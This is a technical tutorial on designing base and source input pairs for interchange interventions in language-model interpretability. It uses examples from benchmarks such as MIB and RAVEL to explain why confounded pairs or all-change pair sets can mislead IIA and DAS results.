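# Designing base and source inputs for interchange interventions in language models

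## What an interchange intervention tests and what a pair of inputs supplies

An interchange intervention is an experiment on the internal state of a neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, records part of its state, and writes that part into a run on a different input. If the answer then changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, this is some evidence that the copied part holds a particular quantity from that algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover understandable algorithms from trained networks, use the method to find where a language model stores information such as the carry in an addition or the country a city belongs to. The choice of the two inputs limits which explanations the experiment can distinguish.

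### Hidden states and causal models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, whole numbers or single digits. It processes them through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a vector for every token position, called the hidden state at that layer and position. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Interpretability researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Layers also move information from earlier positions to later ones, and the model computes its next token from the final vector at the last position. Swapping part of the state therefore requires specifying a site, which is a layer and a token position, or a set of such pairs.

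The algorithm on the other side of the comparison is a causal model. It consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of its parent variables. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), write one for two-digit addition that follows the schoolbook method. With x₁₀ and x₁ as the tens and ones digits of the first number, and y₁₀ and y₁ as those of the second:

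- carry = 1 if x₁ + y₁ exceeds 9, otherwise 0
- ones digit of the answer = (x₁ + y₁) mod 10
- remaining digits of the answer = x₁₀ + y₁₀ + carry

The hypothesis is that some part of the language model's state plays the role of the carry. Correct sums aren't enough to show this, because a model might add correctly without computing a carry.

### The same swap in the algorithm and in the network

The experimenter performs corresponding interventions on the causal model and the language model. In the causal model, the experimenter runs the algorithm on the source input and records the value of the chosen variable, then runs it on the base input with that variable fixed at the recorded value and everything downstream recomputed. In the language model, the experimenter records the state at the chosen site during the source run, uses it to overwrite the same part of the state during the base run,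 and lets the later layers continue from there. The experimenter then compares the two answers. Because the causal model is fully known, its answer can be computed in advance and serves as the prediction.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the base input "17+25=" and the source input "30+47=". In the base, 7 + 5 is 12, so the carry is 1, the tens come to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. In the source, 0 + 7 is 7, so the carry is 0. If this 0 replaces the base's carry, the tens come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, while the ones digit is still 2. The causal model then gives 32, a wrong answer to both sums, and the experimenter checks whether the language model also gives 32.

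The wrong answer 32 is useful because other explanations of what the swap moved would give different outputs. If the swap had moved nothing relevant, the language model would still answer 42. If it had moved the entire answer, the output would be 77, the sum of the source. A site holding the tens digit of the answer would give 72, and one holding the ones digit would give 47. Many pairs would not separate all of these explanations. With 38+47 as the source, for instance, the carry is 1 in both inputs, so the causal model predicts 42, the same output as an intervention with no effect.

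A pair supplies two hidden states, one to write into and one to copy from, and through the causal model it also supplies a prediction. A Stanford AI Lab blog post introducing the method uses a network that adds three numbers and a causal model that sums the first two before adding the third. The base [1, 3, 5] gives 9 and the source [4, 5, 6] gives 15. Replacing the base's intermediate sum, 4, with the source's, 9, gives 9 + 5 = 14. How informative the prediction is depends partly on the variable. Two random inputs will usually disagree on an intermediate sum because it can take many values, whereas they agree about half the time on a carry, which can take only two.

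The 17+25 case is a schematic example, not a finding about real models. When Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry in two open-weight models, their best method matched the causal model's answer on 65 percent of pairs at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. No method exceeded 44 percent in Gemma-2 2B, a level they describe as chance. They say these models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a form that linear methods miss.

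### Swapping a subspace

Copying a whole hidden vector is crude, because one vector usually holds many things at once. The usual refinement is to swap some features of the vector and leave the rest alone. A featurizer is a map from the hidden vector to a set of features that the experimenter can swap separately, together with an inverse map that turns the altered features back into a hidden vector. The simplest interesting featurizer is a rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, rotate both hidden vectors into a new coordinate system, take the first k coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotate back. With R for the rotation and D for a diagonal matrix that has k ones followed by zeros, the new state is

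h = Rᵀ(D R h_source + (I − D) R h_base)

Writing P for RᵀDR, which projects onto the k-dimensional subspace being swapped, this becomes

h = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

The new vector matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it. Setting P = I swaps the whole vector, which is whole-state patching. A diagonal P of ones and zeros swaps individual coordinates of the vector, loosely called neurons.

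The same equation rearranges to h = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), which shows that the intervention can only add some portion of the difference between the two states to the base state. If no pair in a data set differs along some direction, adding that direction to the subspace or removing it won't change any result.

A toy network from the same paper shows why subspaces matter and how much the result depends on the source. It computes "p and q" for two true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0. Its two hidden neurons are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. The causal variable is the value of p. With (false, true) as the base, the network's output is −1.2, or "false". Setting p to "true" from a source should change the answer to "true". Using (true, true) as the source, Geiger and colleagues show that swapping the first neuron fails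 but swapping a rotated direction works. The table adds results for a second source and a whole-state swap, computed from the same weights.

| Part swapped | Source (true, true) | Source (true, false) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron only | −0.26, false | 0.08, true |
| Whole hidden vector | 0.08, true | −0.52, false |
| Direction (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |

The prediction is "true" in both columns, and the network is the same throughout. The whole vector appears to encode p if we test only the first source, and the first neuron appears to if we test only the second. Testing both pairs rules out these two candidates and leaves only the rotated direction.

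### Interchange intervention accuracy

One matching answer is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs and report the share that match. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set D of pairs (b, s), with b the base and s the source,

IIA = (1/|D|) × (number of pairs in D on which the language model under intervention gives the answer of the causal model under intervention)

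An IIA of 100 percent means that the swap at the chosen site had the effect the causal model predicts on every pair tried. What this shows about the language model is harder to determine and depends on the pairs.

Definitions of IIA differ slightly in how they treat the set of pairs. The 2023 paper averages equally over every possible combination of base and source. That is feasible for a small artificial task, but nobody can enumerate all text inputs, so researchers have to choose a sample. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines IIA as an expected value under a probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher must specify. The IIA for a given site and variable therefore depends on this counterfactual distribution. *Causal Abstraction* also describes an extreme case in which the base and source are always the same input, so the swap does nothing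 and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

IIA counts exact matches, which does not suit every causal model. In MIB's indirect object identification task, the language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The causal model for this task predicts how strongly the language model prefers one name over the other, so Mueller and colleagues measure the squared error of that prediction instead.

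### Learning what to swap

Nobody can guess the right subspace in a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Early work searched by brute force over groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the 2023 paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent. Each training example contains a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable to intervene on, and the counterfactual label, which is the answer the causal model gives after its own intervention. With a single source, the inputs form a pair in the sense used here. Training starts from random orthogonal directions. At each step, the method runs the base and source inputs through the language model, swaps the current subspace, and computes the cross-entropy loss between the resulting output distribution and the counterfactual label. It then adjusts the directions to reduce that loss. The language model's weights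 stay frozen, so training changes only the choice of subspace.

The experimenter chooses the number of directions, k. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions and trained on about 30,000 pairs. For a variable that stores an answer token, they allowed half the dimensions of the residual stream, reasoning that token identities take more dimensions to represent.

DAS can do much better than brute-force search. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Using whether each pair matched as the two causal variables, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 100 percent, while the best groups of neurons from the brute-force search reached 60 percent.

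Other methods take their features ready-made and learn only which of them to swap. The selection device is a mask, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 means "take this feature from the source" and 0 means "keep the base". During training the mask values slide toward one end or the other. Mueller and colleagues fit masks over three kinds of features:

- the plain coordinates of the hidden vector, which they call neurons
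- principal components, the orthogonal directions along which a collection of hidden vectors varies most
- features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild hidden vectors out of a much larger dictionary of features, few of them active at a time

For neurons and principal components, a finished mask amounts to a projection P, as in DAS. Sparse autoencoders don't quite fit this form because they reconstruct the vector imperfectly, so Mueller and colleagues add the base input's reconstruction error back after the swap.

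The masks, unlike the three kinds of features, depend on the causal model because they are trained on the same pairs and counterfactual labels as DAS. Whole-state patching requires no training, but researchers still usually try many layers and positions and report the one with the highest IIA. They therefore use the pairs to help choose what to swap and where, then compute the score on pairs of the same kind.

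### Where the method came from

The technique dates from 2020, when Geiger, Richardson and Potts used an early version on models that judge whether one sentence entails another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed the theory in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They counted a pair as successful when the interventions on the causal model and on the network gave the same result, and they concentrated on pairs for which the intervention changes the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a training objective in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their method, interchange intervention training, adjusts the network until it has the causal structure the researcher wants. DAS applies the same kind of objective to the subspace and leaves the network unchanged.

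Many papers use the term "activation patching" for the same operation, though some also use it for adding noise or setting activations to zero. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose keeping "interchange intervention" for the narrower sense. MIB uses the term "counterfactual input" for the source.

MIB was created because researchers kept testing new interpretability methods on their own tasks with their own metrics, which made the methods hard to compare. One of its two tracks scores methods that find circuits, the sets of components and connections a model needs for a task. The other, which is the relevant one here, scores methods that locate causal variables. Both tracks include indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions. The second track adds a task on the attributes of cities. Public leaderboards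 score submitted methods on a private test set. Among the baselines, DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The benchmark fixes the source inputs for each base input because its creators hold that the choice of source largely defines the task.

### What the designer has to decide

Outside a benchmark, researchers have to choose the input pairs themselves. Suppose someone wants to test the carry hypothesis with 17+25 as the base. They first need to decide which values should differ in the source. The source 30+47 changes all four digits as well as the carry, while 12+21 changes the carry but keeps both tens digits. They also need to decide how many pairs should have a new predicted answer and how many should keep the old one, and whether the sums should appear as bare symbols, in a fixed question such as "What is 17 plus 25?", or in ordinary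 prose. Positions need matching too, and this can depend on the model. The number 25 is one token in Llama-3.1 and two in Gemma-2, so "the second number" is a single position in Llama-3.1 but a choice of positions in Gemma-2. Finally, every pair needs a label, which is the answer the causal model predicts after the intervention. With the carry from either source, the label for 17+25 is 32 instead of the true sum, 42. A researcher with a different causal model could assign a different label to the same pair.

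## Choosing which variables differ between base and source

A pair of inputs is informative only if rival hypotheses about the swap predict different answers for it. Take the base 17+25 again, this time with 12+21 as the source. The source has no carry, so a swap that moves the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. A swap that moves the tens digit of the answer should also produce 32, because 12+21 is 33. If the language model answers 32, the result fits both hypotheses. With 30+47 as the source, the carry hypothesis still predicts 32, but the tens-digit hypothesis predicts 72.

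Let q be the share of pairs in a data set on which hypotheses A and B predict different answers, and suppose the site behaves exactly as B describes. Its IIA under A is then 1 − q, because the model's answer matches A's prediction only on the pairs where A and B agree. If q is 0, A scores 100 percent even though B is correct, and adding more pairs of the same kind can't reveal the mistake.

### Position and label in multiple-choice questions

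A language model answering a multiple-choice question might first determine which option is correct and then look up that option's label. Mueller and colleagues represent these steps in a causal model with one variable for the correct option's position and another for the output label. The two variables are hard to tell apart in ordinary questions because the second option, for example, is always labeled B.

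Suppose the base labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct, so the answer is C. The source can move the correct option to fourth place, use the labels K, B, Q and D, or do both. The predicted answers are as follows.

| Source | Source's own answer | Swap carries nothing | Swap carries the position | Swap carries the answer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, C, P, A; fourth option correct | A | C | A | A |
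| K, B, Q, D; second option correct | B | C | C | B |
| K, B, Q, D; fourth option correct | D | C | A | D |

When only the position changes, carrying the position and carrying the label both give A. When only the labels change, carrying the position gives the same answer as carrying nothing. Only the joint change gives a different answer in each column. There, carrying the position gives A, which is a wrong option in the base and doesn't appear in the source, so a model that outputs A has probably combined the source's position with the base's list of labels.

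Together, the first two rows separate all three hypotheses, much as the two sources did for the toy "p and q" network, but averaging over the rows can hide the differences. Suppose each kind of source supplies a third of the pairs and we score a site for the position variable. A site that carries the label instead is right only on the first row, and a site that carries nothing is right only on the second, so both score 33 percent. Separate scores for each kind of source would distinguish these two failures.

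MIB uses all three kinds of source, with randomly chosen letters as the new labels. Each prompt states the color of an object and asks for it, so the model needs no outside knowledge. One example says that salmon meat is pink and asks for its color, with gray, black, white and pink as options A to D. In the source that changes both position and label, the options are labeled E, Z, F and L, and pink is third. The model should therefore answer C if the intervention carries over the position, and F if it carries over the label.

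These pairs don't test a further rival hypothesis, that the site carries the correct color. That color is pink in both inputs, so patching a site that carries "pink" would still produce the base's own answer, D, and the site would appear to carry nothing. A source about yellow salmon wouldn't help, because yellow isn't among the base's options and the color hypothesis would make no definite prediction. A better source would make white the correct color, put it first and label it E. The model would then answer A if the site carries the position, E if it carries the label, C if it carries the color, and D if it carries none of these. Whether this is worth doing depends on the question. The causal model in MIB treats the step from the text to the position as a lookup table and has no variable for the color.

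### What MIB found for the two variables

Mueller and colleagues tried two token positions at each layer, the label of the correct option and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better one. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over the three kinds of source. The first number is the mean over layers, and the number in brackets is the IIA at the best layer.

| Language model | Position, DAS | Position, whole-state patching | Label, DAS | Label, whole-state patching |
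|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 94 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 86 (95) | 35 (99) |

Whole-state patching scores near-perfectly on the label because the hidden vector at the last layer of the last token determines the next token. Copying that vector from the source must therefore copy the source's answer, as Mueller and colleagues point out. The position results are more informative, because on the joint changes the model succeeds only if it gives an answer that neither the base nor the source would produce alone.

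Here DAS does much better than whole-state patching in two of the three models. In Llama-3.1, the best whole-state swap reaches 68 percent, while swapping a subspace of 16 directions reaches 91 percent, probably because the same vectors hold both variables and swapping the whole state transfers the label along with the position. In Qwen-2.5, however, whole-state patching reaches 99 percent at the best layer. This suggests that the state at that layer already contains the position but not yet the label, so patching all of it can isolate the position.

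In Gemma-2, the subspace for the position appears in the middle layers, first at the label of the correct option and then at the last token. This order is consistent with a model that computes where the answer is and then retrieves it. But the data set is small, with 110 training questions and 50 in each test set.

The most informative sources can also be the hardest for the language model. Qwen-2.5 answered every question correctly when only the position of the answer changed, but only 60 percent when the position changed and the letters were random. Llama-3.1 answered 98 percent of the questions with both changes correctly. MIB drops pairs in which the model gets either input wrong, so filtering for a weak model may remove a larger share of the pairs that best separate the hypotheses than of any other kind.

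### Why the expected answer should differ from the source's own

The multiple-choice table and the carry example share a structure. Let the answer be y = f(v, w), where v is the variable under test and w is everything else the answer depends on. With subscripts for base and source:

- predicted answer after swapping v: f(v_source, w_base)
- the source's own answer: f(v_source, w_source)

If w is the same in both inputs, the experimenter can't tell a site that holds v from a site that holds the finished answer, because patching either one would produce the same output. In the multiple-choice task, w is the list of labels, so the source needs new labels. In the addition task, w includes the tens digits of the two numbers and the ones digit of the answer.

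A base and source chosen to differ only in the variable of interest also differ in everything that variable causes, and in the source those consequences already have exactly the values that a successful swap should produce. This problem is easy to miss because such a pair looks like the cleanest possible experiment, with little else that can leak through the swap.

MIB's addition task shows the problem in practice. Half of its pairs use random sources. The other half hold much of the input and output fixed, which Mueller and colleagues say they did to make unintended effects of the swap less likely. For the base 27+64=91, one of the sources they list is 21+60=81. The carry changes from 1 to 0, while the tens digits of the two addends and the ones digit of the answer stay the same. Swapping in the source's carry should therefore give 81, but so should swapping in the tens digit of its answer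 or the whole answer.

With matched pairs of this kind, DAS appeared to find the carry in Llama-3.1, at the last token in the middle layers. The same search on random sources failed completely. According to the paper's appendix, the subspace probably held the tens digit of the answer, which tracks the carry perfectly in the matched pairs. MIB's headline score of 65 percent for this model averages over both kinds of source, so part of it probably comes from the tens digit rather than the carry.

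Random sources such as 30+47 avoid the problem because they change the tens digits as well. They also help distinguish the carry from the ones digits that determine it. If the site held the source's ones digits, 0 and 7, the model should compute 1 + 2 = 3 for the tens and 7 for the ones, and answer 37, whereas the carry hypothesis predicts 32. With 21+60 as the source for 27+64, both hypotheses would again predict 81.

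The same principle works for tasks in which the model applies an operation to a stored quantity. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, study models that take both images and text. In their counting task, the model must count objects in an image, such as cabinets, and update the count as the text adds or removes some. In one swap, the base has a count of 2 and an instruction to add three, so its own answer is 5. The source has a count of 12 and a final answer of 11. If the swap moves the count, the model should add three to 12 and answer 15.

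The obvious alternative explanations all predict an output other than 15. If the swap has no effect, the model still answers 5, and if it copies the source's final answer, the model answers 11. If the source had also asked the model to add three, its own answer would have been 15, and an output of 15 could have come from transferring either the count or the final answer.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the same kind of target for looped transformers, which run one block of layers repeatedly. The base keeps its own operation r and receives the state for an entity e from the source, so the expected next state is r(e). The paper compares the result with this computed target and, where appropriate, with what the base would have produced without the swap. It also warns that swapping the entire vector may move several properties together, including how far the computation has progressed.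 Matching the computed target can therefore rule out a copied answer without showing that the swap moved only the state.

### Name and position in indirect object identification

MIB's indirect object task closely parallels the multiple-choice design. Given "After Nick and John spent some time together, Nick offered a nail to", the model should continue with "John". It has to avoid the subject, Nick, which it could track either by the name itself or by whether that name appeared first or second in the opening pair (here, first).

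Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, found that four attention heads (components that move information between token positions) carry both signals. They replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from source inputs that reverse one signal or both. Mueller and colleagues repeated this and then tried to separate the two signals inside the heads, which the earlier study had not attempted.

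To predict how strongly the language model favors the right name over the subject, Mueller and colleagues fitted this formula to their own data:

preference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

Each signal is 1 if the swap leaves it as it was in the base and −1 if the swap reverses it. With no swap the prediction is 2.82. The predictions for each source, computed from the formula, are:

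| Source sentence | What differs from the base | Swap carries position only | Swap carries name only | Swap carries both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Nick …, Nick offered | position | −1.19 | 2.82 | −1.19 |
| John and Nick …, John offered | name | 2.82 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Nick and John …, John offered | name and position | −1.19 | 1.29 | −2.73 |

Again, only the joint change distinguishes all the cases, including the one where the swap transfers no information. The table follows the paper's example sentences. The paper's written description reverses the last two rows, an easy mistake to make because switching the name in the second clause also changes which of the first two names is the subject.

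DAS gave a mean squared error of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name. Swapping whole head outputs gave 2.45 and 2.82, with three of the four heads assigned to the position and the fourth to the name. Mueller and colleagues chose this division after trying every subset. Poor choices did far worse. One that assigned the position to a single badly chosen head gave an error of 12.03.

An error of 2.08 means that predictions typically miss by about 1.4 units. Reversing the position signal should shift the preference by 4.0 units, much more than the typical miss. Reversing the name signal should shift it by only 1.5 units, about the same as the typical miss. Some of the error must come from sentences that don't fit a simple linear formula, no matter how well the features match the variables. Still, the evidence that the two signals can be separated is stronger for position than for name.

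If the source replaces a name with a random third one, as in "Nick and John …, Bob offered", the comparison is between the right name and an unrelated one. Mueller and colleagues note that this is a different task from simply producing the indirect object. MIB uses such sources in its other track to find circuits, but not to separate name from position.

### Different pairs for different variables

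A causal model with several variables may need a different kind of base-source pair for each variable. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study short stories in which two characters each fill a container, and a language model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the language model first finds a pointer to the right place in the story and then uses it to fetch the word stored there.

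Suppose the base story mentions "beer" first and "coffee" second, and the answer is "coffee". A useful source reverses the order of events and changes the drinks, so that its answer is "tea" and comes first. Moving the pointer from the source to the base should then give "beer", moving the fetched word should give "tea", and moving nothing should leave "coffee". This is the multiple-choice design with drinks in place of labels. Other variables in the study's causal model concern how the language model ties each character to a container and a drink. A pair that separates pointer from word doesn't test those links, and the study uses other pairs for them.

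### How pairing decides what a learned subspace captures

When a method such as DAS learns the subspace, the pairs both test a hypothesis and determine which subspaces score well in training. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* to obtain two different subspaces from the same kind of hidden state.

A language model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" will often still reply "Madrid". Across the eight models Yoon and colleagues tested, between 37 and 71 percent of originally correct answers stayed the same when the question was negated. They wanted to know whether negation changes the model's representation of what kind of answer the question needs, or only its ranking of answers of that kind. They trained two subspaces on questions without negation, in both cases swapping the state at the final token of the prompt.

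For the preference among answers, they paired questions from one category. With "What is the capital of Spain?" as the base and "What is the capital of France?" as the source, the swap should move the model from "Madrid" toward "Paris". The loss is the negative log-probability of the source's answer:

loss = −log P(source's answer | base input, with the subspace taken from the source)

For the category itself, they paired questions from different categories. For each pair, their targets were two reference answers drawn from training examples in the source's category, instead of the source's own answer, and they rewarded the model for making those targets more likely. If the source is a capital-city question with the answer "Paris", the targets might be two other capitals.

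Within-category and cross-category pairs keep out unwanted information in different ways. Within a category, base and source need the same kind of answer. The intervention adds only part of the difference between their two states, so it leaves what they share, including the category, unchanged. Across categories, both the kind of answer and the particular answer differ, so the pairing can't hold either constant. The labels then have to keep out the particular answer, which they can do by including other cities, such as Rome and Lisbon, because a subspace that moves only "Paris" will barely raise the probability of those.

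Neither method is foolproof. In the within-category pairs, the target is the source's own answer, so a swap that copied the whole answer would satisfy the objective just as well as one that moved a preference. To check for problems like this, Yoon and colleagues compare each learned subspace with five random ones of the same size, with a swap of the entire state, and with a swap of everything outside the subspace. They also apply the category subspace to pairs within a category, where it should have little effect on which answer the model prefers. They don't force the two subspaces to be orthogonal, so some directions may belong to both.

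With the subspaces fixed, Yoon and colleagues compared each question with its negated version. Negation mostly shifted the preference part of the state and changed the category part little. Within a category, the shift tended to go in a similar direction, toward the model's most common answer under negation, even when the original answers differed. A model that defaults to this answer does well except when that answer is the one it should avoid. Yoon and colleagues caution that a small change in the category part doesn't prove that category information still affects the answer to a negated question.

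### Pairs that decide between causal models

Sometimes we need to distinguish between different causal models, not just between variables in one model. For example, a network that adds three numbers could start by adding the first two, the last two, or the first and third, and then add the remaining number. All three algorithms give the same sums, so we can't tell from the network's accuracy which one it uses.

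Suppose the base is [1, 3, 5], from the three-number example used to introduce the method, and the source is [4, 5, 6]. If the swapped site holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14, as before. If it holds the sum of the last two, the output should be 1 + 11 = 12, and if it holds the sum of the first and third, 10 + 3 = 13. This one pair is enough to distinguish the three groupings. If the last number of the source were 8 instead of 6, the pair would not distinguish the first two groupings, because both would predict 14.

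A simple rule explains when this happens. The base adds up to 9, and the swap adds the differences between source and base for whichever numbers the site carries. For the source [4, 5, 6] the differences are 3, 2 and 1. Carrying the last two adds 3, and so does carrying the first number alone, so even this source confuses a partial sum with a single number. With differences of 1, 2 and 4, every combination has its own total. The source [2, 5, 9] has these differences:

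| Numbers carried from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| none | 9 |
| first | 10 |
| second | 11 |
| first and second | 12 |
| third | 13 |
| first and third | 14 |
| second and third | 15 |
| all three | 16 |

A data set of random pairs serves the same purpose, though less neatly. Some pairs will contain coincidences, but these vary between pairs, so they don't all favor the same wrong hypothesis.

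In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the three-number sum. They found that a combination in which different algorithms account for different inputs described the network better than any single simple algorithm. This makes rival causal models harder to compare, because if the network works differently on different inputs, the mix of inputs in the pairs affects which model scores best overall.

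### What a low score can mean

Good pairs protect against false positives, but a negative result can still be hard to interpret. In the spatial-state study, for example, Zhang and Lu ran 384 swap trials, and the model never gave the computed target, such as 15 in the case above. The output matched the source's final answer in 24 trials, but at least 11 of those matches can't have been caused by the swap, because only 13 answers changed in all.

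Qwen3.5-9B, the main model used for the internal interventions, can do the arithmetic, since it solved all 160 problems when the text gave the starting count and the operations without an image. It solved 35 percent with the image and no stated count, and 100 percent when the text stated the count alongside the image. The swaps may have failed because the count is stored elsewhere, or in several places at once, so that replacing one copy has no effect. It may also be that the model often doesn't apply the operation to a stored count when it works from an image, in which case there is no variable to swap.

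A third possibility is that a swapped state may contain the right count but lack whatever marks it as the count to be updated. A further experiment by Zhang and Lu makes this plausible. They gave the model problems about the spatial relation between two objects, such as which is to the left. The model answered 37 of 47 correctly when the prompt stated the correct relation as a fact about the objects, but only 9 when it stated the same relation as an entry in an unrelated register. The information was in the prompt both times, but the model generally used it only when it was presented in the right role.

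When a search for the carry uses tightly matched pairs and ends in a low score on held-out pairs, the cause can also be unclear. If the held-out set is small, chance alone can move the score by several points. With 64 pairs, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for a score near 50 percent. If the score on the training pairs is high, the subspace worked on those pairs but failed to transfer, and if it is also low, the search never found a good subspace.

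A low score still has several possible explanations. The model may add without using a carry. It may have a carry at a layer or token position that nobody searched, or encode it in a way that no linear subspace captures, as Mueller and colleagues suggest for their own carry results. The training used to find the carry may also have been too short or had too few examples. But if the matched pairs allow a copied tens digit to pass for a carry, as those in MIB do, a low score counts against both a carry and a copied tens digit at the sites tested.

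Two simple checks can test some of these explanations. Swapping in the source's whole last-layer state at the last token should reproduce the source's next token. If it doesn't, the code or labels probably contain an error. Training the same method with the same number of pairs on a variable the model is known to represent shows whether that much data is enough for that variable. Passing both checks doesn't show that the carry is absent, because it may be harder to find than the comparison variable.

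## Mixing pairs that should change the answer with pairs that should not

If the answer should change on every pair in a set, a high score can't show that the swapped part holds only the variable of interest. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a language model stores a city's continent. The base is "Paris is in the continent of", the source is a sentence about Tokyo, and the expected answer after the swap is "Asia". Swapping a small subspace that holds only the continent should produce this answer, but so should swapping the entire hidden vector for "Paris", since the model may then treat the city as Tokyo in every respect.

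Asking for the country instead distinguishes a swap that transfers only the continent from one that transfers everything about Tokyo. The continent shouldn't affect this answer, so the model should still answer "France" in the first case, but it will answer "Japan" in the second. This pair can't replace the earlier one, because the answer also stays "France" when the swap has no effect. The set needs some pairs that should change the answer, to test whether the swapped part carries the variable, and some that should not, to test whether it carries anything else.

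### Two ways to leave the answer unchanged

The predicted answer stays the same if both inputs have the same value of the variable, or if the base question doesn't depend on the variable.

In an addition task, the base 17+25 and the source 38+47 both have a carry, so swapping only the carry should leave the answer at 42. This pair therefore can't show whether the swap moved the carry, but it can show whether the swap moved other information. If the swap moved the source's ones digits, 8 and 7, the model should answer 45. If it moved the tens digit of the source's answer, the model should answer 82, and if it moved the whole answer, 85.

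The same approach works less well for cities. Paris and Berlin share a continent, so a question about the continent should get "Europe" whether the swap moves nothing, the continent alone or everything about Berlin, and the pair counts as a success in all three cases. Testing whether the swap also moves the country requires a base prompt that asks for the country. A pair whose answer should not change is useful only if the source differs from the base in something else that could affect the answer.

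### The cause and isolation tests in RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) around this problem. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

The base always asks for an attribute, either in a sentence or in an unfinished data record. The source may also ask for an attribute, or it may be a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city without asking anything. For a subspace that supposedly holds attribute A, the scores are:

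- Cause(A) = the share of pairs asking for A on which the model gives the source city's value of A
- Iso(A) = the share of pairs asking for another attribute on which the model still gives the base city's value, averaged over the other attributes
- Disentangle(A) = ½ × (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

In the Paris example, answering "Asia" to the continent question counts toward Cause. Answering "France" to the country question or "French" to the language question counts toward Iso.

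The equal weights matter because each city has five other attributes. If the benchmark pooled equal numbers of questions about all six, only one in six answers would need to change, and a swap that did nothing would score about 83 percent.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on entities and prompts that it handled well, with 94 to 97 percent accuracy depending on the entity type. They swapped the state at the last token of the entity's name, one layer at a time, and reported the highest Disentangle score. The table gives these scores in percent, separately for entities and prompt templates absent from training.

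| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The comparison has no row for leaving the state unchanged, but that score can be roughly estimated. Cause would be 0 if the base and source always had different values, and Iso would equal the model's ordinary accuracy, about 95 percent on average. The mean of the two scores is about 48 percent. The sparse autoencoder scores close to this, and whole-state patching scores below it.

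### Training on both kinds of pair

The DAS row comes from training only on pairs that should change the answer, so the loss does not penalize a subspace for carrying extra information. In one case, intervening on a subspace trained for the continent also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time.

Multi-task DAS adds the isolation pairs to the training loss:

loss = loss on pairs asking for A + average loss on pairs asking for each other attribute

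The added pairs use the answer to the base input as their label. The method is otherwise ordinary DAS, so the gains of 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new templates come from changing the pairs and their weights.

Including both tests also affects which subspace size seems best. Adding dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so a researcher who looked only at Cause would tend to choose too large a subspace. The choice of layer can change too. For the country, multi-task DAS already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8 of 32, but Iso rose from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked.

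Country remained hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried. Language and continent could be separated.

A low isolation score has at least two possible explanations. The method may have captured information beyond the target attribute, or the language model may derive one attribute from the other. If the model derives the continent from the country, changing the country from France to Japan should also change the continent to Asia. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, although the swap might have replaced only the information about the country. The isolation labels assume that neither attribute depends on the other inside the language model. A researcher who doubts this should write a causal model with an arrow from country to continent and change the labels to match.

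### The score for doing nothing

For exact-match scoring, we can calculate the no-change score before running any intervention. It is the share of pairs whose predicted answer is the same as the base's own answer, provided the language model gets every base right. With several kinds of pair,

no-change score = sum over kinds of (weight of the kind × share of its pairs whose answer should stay the same)

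For option position, MIB's multiple-choice task uses three equally weighted kinds of pair. Only one kind should keep its answer, so an intervention that never changes the answer scores one third.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) provides a check on this arithmetic. It compares a new method related to DAS with randomly chosen subspaces of the same size. For option position, the random subspaces averaged 33 percent in every model tested, and a separate control with no swap gave 33.3 percent.

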